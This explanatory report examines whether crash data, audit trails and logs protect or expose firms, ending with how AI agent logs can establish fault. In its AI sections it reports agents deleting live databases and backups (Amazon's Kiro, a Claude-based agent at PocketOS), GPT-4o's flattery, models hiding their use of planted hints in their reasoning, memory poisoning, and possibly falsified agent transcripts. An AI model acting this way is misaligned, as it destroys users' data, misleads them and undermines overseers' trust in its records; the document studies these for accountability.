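Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, disclosed more at first after one of its cars hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run into the road from behind an SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA and published an account that drew on the car's data. It said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

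Waymo also estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, its car probably prevented a more serious injury.

The braking figures were measurements, but the comparison with a human driver came from Waymo's own model. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given that it was passing a school at drop-off time with children and double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared. Fast braking is good evidence that the car didn't react too late, but weak evidence that its speed was safe beforehand.

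### Does withholding data pay?

The recordings partly helped Tesla and Cruise. Tesla's snapshot supported its case against McGee, and Cruise's video showed another driver causing the first collision, but each company made this evidence less persuasive by failing to produce or explain all of it. Toyota gained credibility when a regulator read its recorders independently, though openness about crash data did not excuse its misleading statements about known defects. Waymo's early disclosure left it in a better position than Cruise, but it still chose which figures to publish, and outsiders need the underlying logs to check them.

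These four cases cannot show that withholding data usually backfires, since they are public partly because someone found out what was missing. If a company successfully hides a damaging log, the claimant may settle for little or lose, and nobody will record the case as concealment.

Tesla's figures can illustrate the incentive, although Bloom did not find that the company had made such a choice. Suppose a company can either disclose a bad record and settle for $60 million, or hide it and pay $243 million only if someone finds it. Hiding it costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below about 25%. Legal costs, damage to the company's reputation and legal rules on missing records could lower that threshold.

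In the Benavides case, finding the crash snapshot depended on a computer that the Florida police had held for five years. The hacker who found the snapshot for the plaintiffs told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that the same method would no longer work. Users of an online AI service may have no device to recover, because the only full log of what the system did can be on the developer's servers.

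## Do audit trails protect professionals and firms, or expose them?

An audit trail can prove that a doctor responded quickly and also reveal that the same doctor later rewrote the notes. The few studies of electronic medical records and lawsuits mostly suggest that the records protect doctors, though none of the studies is strong. In Britain's Post Office scandal, computer records helped convict hundreds of innocent people, because courts trusted the accounts and the Post Office controlled the detailed data that defendants could have used to challenge them.

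### What an audit trail shows

Hospital software logs each time a staff member opens, adds to or changes a patient's record. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* lists four basic items in these logs: who viewed the record, what they did, when they did it and which patient's record it was. Accounting systems keep similar trails of who entered, changed or approved a payment.

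In an invented example, a patient on Ward 5 receives morphine after an operation and later stops breathing.

| Time | User | Computer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Nurse | Ward 5 | Entered a low breathing rate |
| 14:06 | Doctor | Ward 3 | Opened the patient's vital signs |
| 14:09 | Doctor | Ward 3 | Ordered a lower dose and wrote a note |
| 15:12 | Emergency team | Ward 5 | Recorded that the patient had stopped breathing |
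| 17:41 | Doctor | Ward 3 | Added to the 14:09 note: "Examined patient, alert" |

If the patient's lawyer alleges that the doctor ignored the warning, the log is a good defence, because it shows that the doctor looked at the result within four minutes and lowered the dose three minutes later. But if the lawyer alleges that nobody examined the patient, the last line is damaging, because the doctor added the examination about two and a half hours after the injury. The doctor may have examined the patient and been too busy to write it up, but an openly labelled late entry would have been much easier to defend than a change to the earlier note.

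The log can show that someone opened a result under the doctor's login, but it does not prove that the doctor read it, and a colleague may have used the login. It also omits bedside care that nobody typed in.

People also altered paper notes, and a change of ink or handwriting sometimes gave them away. Investigators can more easily find out who changed an electronic record and when, according to *Electronic health records*. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022) lists alteration among five kinds of documentation problem found in US malpractice cases, and reports that documentation problems play a part in 10–20% of malpractice lawsuits.

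Claimants' lawyers now ask for the audit trail as well as the medical notes. In Vargas v. Lee (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to hand over the audit trail for the period just after a patient's surgery. The court reasoned that the trail could show what care the patient had received and whether the hospital's records were complete and unaltered.

### Do electronic records reduce malpractice claims?

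The most favourable figures come from Quinn and colleagues (2012), who matched surveys of 275 Massachusetts doctors with a malpractice insurer's claims data. Thirty-three of the doctors had faced 51 claims. Of these, 49 were over events before the doctors adopted electronic records and two were over events afterwards. Adjusted for the time doctors spent with and without electronic records, the claim rate with them was about one-sixth of the rate without them.

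That estimate depends on two claims, and its margin of error runs from a 29% reduction to a 96% reduction. Patients can take years to sue, so recent events may have had less time to produce a claim. Other improvements in care over the same years could also have contributed. Even a real reduction would not show that the records helped doctors win lawsuits, since the records may have prevented injuries, for example by warning doctors about dangerous drug combinations.

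An earlier Massachusetts study, *Electronic health records and malpractice claims in office practice* (2008), had a larger sample and a weaker result. Among 1,140 doctors, 6.1% of those with electronic records had a paid claim in their history, compared with 10.8% of those without. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as specialty and practice size, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the paid claims may also have predated the electronic records.

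Anaesthetists worried specifically about how much automated systems record, much as the Australian pilots feared a device that recorded every slight error. Anaesthetists traditionally wrote down blood pressure and heart rate every five minutes and could choose a representative value. Automated systems save every reading, including brief abnormal ones that need no treatment. An article published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) warned that records reaching court would therefore contain many more abnormal values for lawyers to question.

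Three years later, Feldman and Feldman, in *Do anesthesia information systems increase malpractice exposure?*, found little sign of this. They surveyed 55 departments with automated records, and 24 replied. These departments reported 41 malpractice cases since adopting the systems. Claimants dropped 30 of the cases, and the other 11 went on to settlement or litigation. No department reported that the automated record had hindered the defence in any case. Eighteen departments called the technology valuable for managing risk, and three more called it essential.

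The survey is good evidence that no disaster followed when departments adopted the systems, but weak evidence that the systems protected anyone. Most American malpractice claims end without payment anyway, and the survey had no comparison group with handwritten records. Departments that had bought the systems may have been inclined to approve of them, and more than half of the departments contacted did not reply.

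Doctors gave a more mixed account in a survey reported by Claims Journal (2007). Almost a fifth had faced a malpractice case that relied on electronic documentation, and 55% of that group said the documentation had helped. Nearly 20% of all respondents said their insurer offered a discount for having an electronic system, which suggests that some insurers expected fewer or cheaper claims.

Video recording has not clearly reduced malpractice claims either. At a neurosurgery practice in Phoenix, 15,254 patients used video recordings of their clinic visits between 2015 and 2017, and none of them filed a claim. But *Medico-Legal Implications of Video Recordings of Clinic Visits in Malpractice Claims* found no significant difference in claim rates between the four doctors who used video most and their colleagues. The margin of error was about a quarter of a claim per doctor per year, so the study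 could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

Electronic records also create new risks of error. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes 248 malpractice claims, gathered over two years, to which such records contributed. About two-thirds involved users' mistakes, such as entering the wrong information, and 40–60% involved the system itself; some involved both. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* points out that staff may also copy old text into new notes, or write notes so long that colleagues cannot find what matters. A copied sentence about an examination that never took place can harm the patient and later discredit the doctor. The 248 claims cannot show whether electronic records hurt doctors overall, because nobody made a matching count of claims that the records helped to defeat.

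### Fetal monitoring as legal protection

Many obstetricians defend continuous electronic fetal monitoring partly as insurance against lawsuits. Sensors track the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions throughout labour and produce a permanent tracing. The main alternative is for a midwife or nurse to listen to the heartbeat at set intervals and write down the result.

A Cochrane review by Alfirevic and colleagues (2017) combined 13 trials involving more than 37,000 women. Most of the trials compared the two methods. A relative risk below 1 means the outcome was less common with continuous monitoring.

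| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the baby around birth | 0.86 | 0.59–1.23 |
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84–3.63 |
| Caesarean section | 1.63 | 1.29–2.07 |

Continuous monitoring halved the risk of seizures, which were already rare, but had no detectable effect on deaths or cerebral palsy. It also raised the caesarean rate by 63%. Most of the trials are decades old, and even combined they were too small to rule out a modest reduction in deaths.

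The fetal heart-rate tracing is also a poor predictor of lasting harm. Nelson and colleagues (1996) estimated that only about one in 500 babies of normal birth weight whose tracings had either of two worrying patterns later had cerebral palsy. In a lawsuit, the jury already knows that the baby was injured, and the claimant's expert can point to a place on the tracing and say the doctor should have operated then. Hindsight can affect experts too. Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues (2011) found that clinicians interpreted tracings differently when they knew that the baby had done badly.

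Thomas Sartwelle, an American lawyer who defends doctors, has argued for these reasons that the monitor mainly supplies claimants with evidence. A normal tracing can still help a hospital, for instance by suggesting the injury happened before labour. Lacking an adequate record is also risky. Berglund and colleagues (2008) reviewed Swedish compensation claims and concluded that poor care around labour had harmed 177 babies. In 173 of these cases staff had failed to monitor the baby properly, and in 126 they had neglected signs of distress.

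Nobody has counted how often tracings help each side, so there is little evidence that they protect doctors. There is much stronger evidence that tracings lead to extra caesareans. A record that staff keep partly for their own defence can therefore change how they treat patients, sometimes for the worse.

### How Horizon's figures convicted sub-postmasters

British sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract. From about 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them.

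Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon data, the Law Gazette reports. There were 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), so the average rose from about eight a year to more than 50.

The sub-postmasters were monitored, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. Branch staff could see their own accounts and some reports, but Fujitsu had a much more detailed audit trail of each transaction, as well as internal logs of known software errors. The Post Office could request the transaction data but often prosecuted sub-postmasters without it.

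Jo Hamilton, who ran a Post Office branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting over a shortfall of about £36,000. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including hers. It found no evidence that the Post Office had obtained the detailed Horizon data in her case. There was also no proof that any money was missing, as opposed to a shortage that Horizon had generated.

Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly sought more disclosure and asked the court to stop the case, without success. In October 2010 the jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, although the judge had reminded them that there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money. She was pregnant when she went to prison. Days before the trial, Post Office lawyers had received a report of a Horizon bug that affected about 60 branches, but the defence never received it. The report concerned a newer version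 of the software than Misra had used, but it was relevant to whether Horizon could be trusted.

Fujitsu's hidden error logs eventually became central evidence in a civil case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters. In 2019 the High Court ruled that the original system was "not remotely robust" and that bugs could create false shortfalls. The court also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that these could look like the sub-postmaster's own. Even a complete audit trail can therefore implicate the wrong person if someone else can act under that person's name.

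The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for unexplained losses, so an accurate record could have helped them a great deal. Horizon harmed them instead, because its errors led to the accusations and the Post Office, their accuser, controlled the data they needed to defend themselves.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted this rule repealed. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Critics of the rule thought it could make sound prosecutions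 fail on technical grounds. Mayer Brown notes that civil courts have no equivalent presumption.

A defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and that evidence may be on the accuser's servers. Baroness Kidron raised this problem with ministers in a House of Lords debate in March 2026, asking how people could make their case "without having proper access to the system" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The government's answer, according to DIGIT, is that the Horizon injustices came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that a different presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court.

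The government is right that the old rule was no guarantee. Mayer Brown says most of the 90 earlier convictions came after Horizon's first use in 1996, while section 69 still applied. The Post Office also prosecuted people on the basis of Capture, an earlier accounting program that was also faulty. But a duty to show that the software was reliable would at least have obliged prosecutors to ask Fujitsu about known bugs, and defence lawyers could have challenged the answers. The presumption also affects disclosure, because a prosecutor who need not prove that the software works has less reason to look for evidence that it does not.

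Reform has been slow. The government invited evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69, and in March she offered a milder version that would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that the court found reliable. She withdrew it after the minister promised to address the problem through procedural rules. Lord Arbuthnot said in the same debate that France, Germany and India all set stricter conditions for computer evidence, and that their criminal courts still functioned.

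On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The draft covers compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence and would not abolish the presumption. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) warn of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked. That concern is reasonable, since phone records, bank statements and breath tests all come from computers. It is a weaker objection to Chakrabarti's second version, which would have admitted unchallenged evidence. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the rules on computer evidence.

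### Can paperwork alone protect a firm?

A firm can also create records of its good intentions, such as an anti-harassment policy, a complaints procedure or a register of staff training. These show that the firm has a system, but not whether the system works.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that American judges often fail to make this distinction. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues analysed about 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They checked whether the judge mentioned the employer's procedures, treated them as relevant, and finally deferred to them, which meant taking their existence as evidence of compliance without properly examining whether they worked. Deference became more common over the period.

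In Edelman's account, the law is vague about what employers must do, so personnel managers and lawyers devise procedures that look fair, and other firms copy them. Once most large employers have such procedures, judges come to see them as what a law-abiding employer does, so the firms have in effect helped write the standard by which courts judge them.

In 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers' procedures a formal role in some claims of harassment by a supervisor. Under Faragher v. City of Boca Raton and a companion case, an employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it offered. An employee who stayed silent for fear of retaliation may then lose, even if the fear was well founded, unless the court looks at what happened to earlier complainants.

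Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argued more broadly in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that if courts reduce liability for firms with compliance programmes but cannot easily tell good programmes from bad ones, firms will buy the cheapest one that looks convincing. The law then deters too little misconduct, and firms spend money on procedures that achieve little. The same worry applies to the safety documents that AI developers publish.

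Edelman's evidence is limited because whether a judge examined a procedure properly is a matter of judgement, and because published opinions leave out the many disputes that settle. Judges can also be right to defer to an employer's complaints procedure, since a working one is relevant to whether the employer took care.

Criminal sentencing is also a partial counterexample to Krawiec. Since 1991, US guidelines have offered convicted organisations a lower fine if they had an effective compliance programme. For an organisation with the usual starting score, the reduction cuts the minimum fine by 60%. Yet the US Sentencing Commission reported that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between 1992 and 2021 received it. Judges have not granted the reduction for paperwork alone. But prosecutors also consider compliance programmes when deciding whether to bring charges, so some firms may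 have been protected before a judge was involved.

### When written procedures change behaviour

The main reply to Edelman and Krawiec is that procedures can do real good even if firms adopt them for legal reasons. Some of the best evidence comes from the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which requires the team to confirm aloud, among other things, the patient's identity and the site of the operation. When eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and major complications from 11% to 7% (Haynes et al., 2009).

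That study had no control group, but Haugen and colleagues (2015) later introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. This is strong evidence that a documented routine can change what professionals do.

The results were very different when Ontario told its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. The death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and complications hardly changed, although the hospitals reported using the checklists in almost every operation. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, so there was less room for improvement. Some teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist calls for.

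Employment procedures also vary in how well they work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a committee or a member of staff responsible for the result was more effective. A court could ask for similar evidence, such as who was responsible for complaints, how quickly they acted and what happened to the people who complained. Completed forms alone would not provide this evidence, just as ticked checklists from Ontario and Norway would look much the same.

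## What do AI systems record, and can the record show who was at fault?

A detailed log can often show whether a harmful action came from a user's request, a company's settings or the AI model itself. It usually cannot show why training produced a model that acts that way, or whether a safer design was feasible. AI logs are also less independent than flight recorders, because the companies that may be at fault usually write and store them.

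Logs matter most for AI agents, which act through tools such as databases, email and payment services. A user can save a chatbot's harmful answer, but an agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody watches.

### What each part of the log can prove

The operator's instructions in the table, also called the system prompt, are standing rules that the deployer or developer gives the model before the user types anything.

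| Part of the log | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | What the user asked for | What the user meant |
| Operator's instructions | Which rules applied | Whether the model could follow them reliably |
| Model version and settings | Which system was running | Why that version behaves as it does |
| Outputs | What the system told the user | Whether the user relied on it |
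| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before acting | What actually drove the action |
| Tool calls and permissions | What the system did, and what it had access to | Whether it should have had that access |
| Safety-filter flags | Whether an automatic check raised a warning | Whether a better filter would have caught more |
| Human review decisions | Who approved an action, and when | Whether that person checked it properly |

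*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and the agent's own errors in handling information. The paper treats a user's messages as evidence only of the circumstances, and the agent's responses and actions as possible evidence of all three. It also recommends keeping whatever the agent read, such as web pages and emails, because an attacker can hide instructions there.

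When a log leaves out a model's inputs, the model can appear to be at fault for a problem those inputs caused. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which false information planted in agents' shared memory looked like a fault in the model. A company that makes this mistake may retrain the model when it should clean up the memory, so developers have their own reason to want a full log of inputs.

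Even when all these records exist, they may be in different places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was in use, what instructions and settings it had, and who approved them. In many companies, that information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes a single time-stamped record that links each technical change to the person who authorised it.

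The evidence may also be split between companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that deployers and tool providers could both keep logs, since the deployer sees the agent's overall behaviour and the tool provider sees the effects on its own service.

Companies may delete logs before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. As with cockpit voice recorders, short retention protects privacy but loses some evidence, and someone who discovers a harm after two months may find no log. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for an initial period, extending it if an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer where the stakes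 are high, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions.

### One deletion, three explanations

In an invented example, a shop keeps its customer records in a live database and gives its programmers a test copy. It uses an AI agent built on another company's model, so the shop is the deployer and the other company is the developer. The agent has a live login and a test login, and the test login should open only the test copy. One morning, the shop finds that the live database has disappeared.

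| Time | Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Operator's instructions | Use the test login for all work on the test copy |
| 10:02 | User's message | An employee asks the agent to delete one of the databases |
| 10:03 | Permissions | Which database the test login opens |
| 10:04 | Tool call | The agent sends a delete command with one of the logins |
| 10:04 | Tool result | Live database deleted |

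The same deletion can have three different explanations, depending on the details of the middle three entries.

| | Points to the user | Points to the deployer's permissions | Points to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database the employee asked to delete | Live | Test | Test |
| Login the agent used | Live | Test | Live |
| Database the test login opened | Test | Live, by mistake | Test |
| Entry that would leave the case undecided if missing | User's message | Login used | Operator's instructions |

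If the employee asked the agent to delete the live database, the agent followed the instruction. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user. But without the employee's message, the log would be equally consistent with the employee asking the agent to delete the test copy and the agent using the wrong login.

The shop's permissions are to blame if the agent used the test login as instructed but someone had connected that login to the live database. If the log does not show which login the agent used, investigators know that the shop made a mistake but not whether it caused the deletion. They also need a record of the permissions at 10:04. If the shop corrects the login that afternoon without keeping a copy of the old settings, it destroys the evidence of its mistake.

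The log suggests the model was at fault if the employee asked for the test copy, the shop had set up both logins correctly, and the agent used the live one anyway. But if the operator's instructions are missing, the developer can argue that the shop may have told the agent to use the live login for everything.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible results of checking whether an agent followed a policy: it complied, it broke the policy, or the record is not enough to tell. If the policy depends on information that the log never captures, the result is always the third, however many other events the log contains. Who benefits then depends on the default outcome, as with a "not sustained" police complaint.

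Even when a log shows clearly where the error entered, more than one party may be to blame. In each version, the shop could have required a second employee to approve the deletion of live data, and whether it should have done so is a separate question.

These explanations can overlap. In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service failed after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says sources told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Both accounts could be true, since an agent can choose a destructive action that correct permissions would have blocked. Without a public log, outsiders cannot judge how reasonable Kiro's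 choice was.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, criticised the model but criticised the systems around it more. The agent had found a credential with very broad permissions, and the hosting provider's interface had accepted the command without asking for confirmation.

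### Can investigators replay the event?

One way to test an explanation is to run the agent again with one thing changed. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose doing this many times and comparing how often the harm occurs. The effect of an event X is:

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X)

Suppose the agent deletes the live database in 95 of 100 replays, but in only 5 of 100 when investigators remove a misleading document from its inputs. The document raises the deletion rate by 90 percentage points, which is strong evidence that it caused the deletion.

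Repetition is necessary because the same input can produce different outputs. Language models usually pick each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. Outputs can vary even at a "temperature" of zero, a setting meant to make the model always pick the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one request 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

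The variation arises because a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. That difference can tip a close choice between two tokens, which can then change all the text that follows.

Engineers can remove this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model, but the system did about 61.5% less work in the same time. The fix also works only while the hardware and software stay the same. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore doesn't guarantee exact replay on commercial services, and instead reports how often the replayed actions match the originals.

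Investigators also need the original model, and developers regularly retire old ones. The Florida Autopilot case reached a verdict more than six years after the crash, far longer than most AI models stay on sale. A developer could store a retired model and its settings for investigators. But they would also need a saved copy of every reply the agent received from its tools, because the websites and databases it used will have changed.

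### Is written reasoning evidence of motive?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text may not reflect what produced the action, so an agent's stated plan to ignore its instructions may not be the confession it looks like, and careful-looking reasoning may not be good evidence in a developer's favour. In experiments summarised by *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models frequently used a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites similar problems without planted hints. For example, a model may argue that X is greater than Y and, when asked the reverse, that Y is greater than X.

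Reasoning tends to be more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether models needed their reasoning by deleting single steps and checking whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the deleted step was necessary 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. For most of the 16 models tested, most reasoning steps made little difference to the answer. Newer models have replaced these, so the exact figures are dated, but a court would still need evidence about the particular model and type of task.

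Designers of logging systems disagree about what to do with this text. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and the developer's contract may forbid customers to log it. Sardianos and colleagues would store it as something that itself needs explaining, not as proof of a cause. Their approach seems best, because investigators can use a plan written before a deletion to decide where to look, even if the plan proves nothing by itself.

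A model's later explanations are even weaker evidence. When someone asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it produced what Crane called "a written confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. The agent could have written this by comparing its instructions with what had happened, so the confession adds little to the log.

### What a complete log leaves open

Finding the decisive step in a long log is difficult. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study of failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. Experts had marked where each failure began. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. The logs were available, so the difficulty was in interpreting them. Newer models may do better.

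Some failures have no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "diffuse causation", where harm emerges from many actions that were each reasonable. Replay can be misleading in a related case. Suppose two agents each send the command that deletes the shop's database. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still deletes it, so each has an effect of 0. Removing both prevents the deletion, so together they have an effect of 1. Sardianos and colleagues measure the difference:

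ρ = [v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)] / v(all agents)

Here ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, so investigators should not clear the agents one at a time. But ρ does not determine which company should pay. That may depend more on who authorised each agent than on which agent acted.

A log of an incident also cannot show how training led to it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Conversation logs could show the flattery, but Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. They recommend that developers keep a log of changes to training data, feedback and methods for every version, so that investigators can at least narrow down the possible causes.

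A log records only the system the developer built, so it cannot by itself show whether a safer design was feasible. In the shop example, the log may prove that the model chose the wrong login, but not how often it makes that mistake or whether different training would have prevented it. Judging feasibility would require test results, comparisons with rival models and an estimate of what a safer version would cost.

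### How hash chains expose tampering

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the log. Most agents use a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). A company could also edit its own log after an accident.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

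h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

If the shop later changes "test" to "live" in entry 2, h₂ changes, and h₃ no longer matches. The shop could hide the change by recalculating h₃ and every later fingerprint, so it must regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone it doesn't control. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can rewrite. In tests on simulated workloads, their system detected every edit, deletion and reordering. Publishing the fingerprints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

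The chain proves only that an entry has not changed since the company recorded it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not promise that every event reaches the recorder, and an attacker who takes control of the computer can write false entries from then on. On Horizon, a hash chain would have preserved any transaction that Fujitsu staff inserted into a branch's accounts.

Sardianos and colleagues reduce the problem of missing entries by numbering each entry and placing the recorders outside the agents' control. If entry 58 follows entry 56, investigators know that entry 57 is missing. But if an agent acts through a channel that has no recorder, there will be no gap in the numbers.

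A published fingerprint could help prove that an entry once existed. The plaintiffs in the Florida Autopilot case could prove this only with data recovered from the car. But a fingerprint doesn't give anyone access to the entry, which the company may still withhold or lose.

### Proposals for AI flight recorders

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), before today's AI agents existed. It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and internal status. They argued that investigators would need this data to find out why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it.

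*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The field for each decision and its reason is optional, as are those for sensor readings and movements, so a robot could meet the standard without recording why it did anything.

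Proposals from 2026 concentrate on actions instead of reasons. The recorder designed by Bindschaedler and colleagues has eight fields for each action:

- the action the model proposed
- the automatic policy checks
- any human approval
- the exact command that ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had read and the environment it was working in
- the software versions
- any other agent that had delegated the task

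In the shop example, these fields would show that the command had run in the live environment. But no field is specifically for the user's original request, which investigators would need to determine whether the employee or the model made the error. The list in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) does include the task or prompt behind each action.

Delay does not seem to be the main obstacle to recording what AI agents do. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checks each tool call before it runs, can hold it for human approval, and writes a signed record in a hash chain. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The system reliably identified the agent that made the call but not everyone who had passed the task along.

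These designs still do not settle whether the records are independent of the agents they monitor. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that an aircraft's recorder is trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and independent investigators open it, whereas an agent's log is more like a logbook the crew writes. The paper proposes using a secure chip to confirm which software wrote the log. Investigators would still have to check the log's entries about who authorised an action and why.

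### What outsiders reconstructed from OpenAI's records

A July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tested how much outsiders can learn from a developer's logs. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the activity to OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected.

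Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and a store of more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used these to work out the order of the main events and which models were responsible for nearly all the activity. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

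The records had several weaknesses. Transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts were missing small parts. Some contained false entries. Those the investigators found were minor and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. The investigation did not cover how training had contributed. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

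The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too much to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. METR also could not rule out that these agents had misled it, since they used one of the models under investigation. Full access to a log may therefore be of limited use to a claimant who cannot afford the experts and computing power to analyse it.

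The investigators also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. They began with about 285 transcripts the company had selected, and received the larger set only after pointing out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR said nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

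## Have AI developers' logs helped or hurt them in court?

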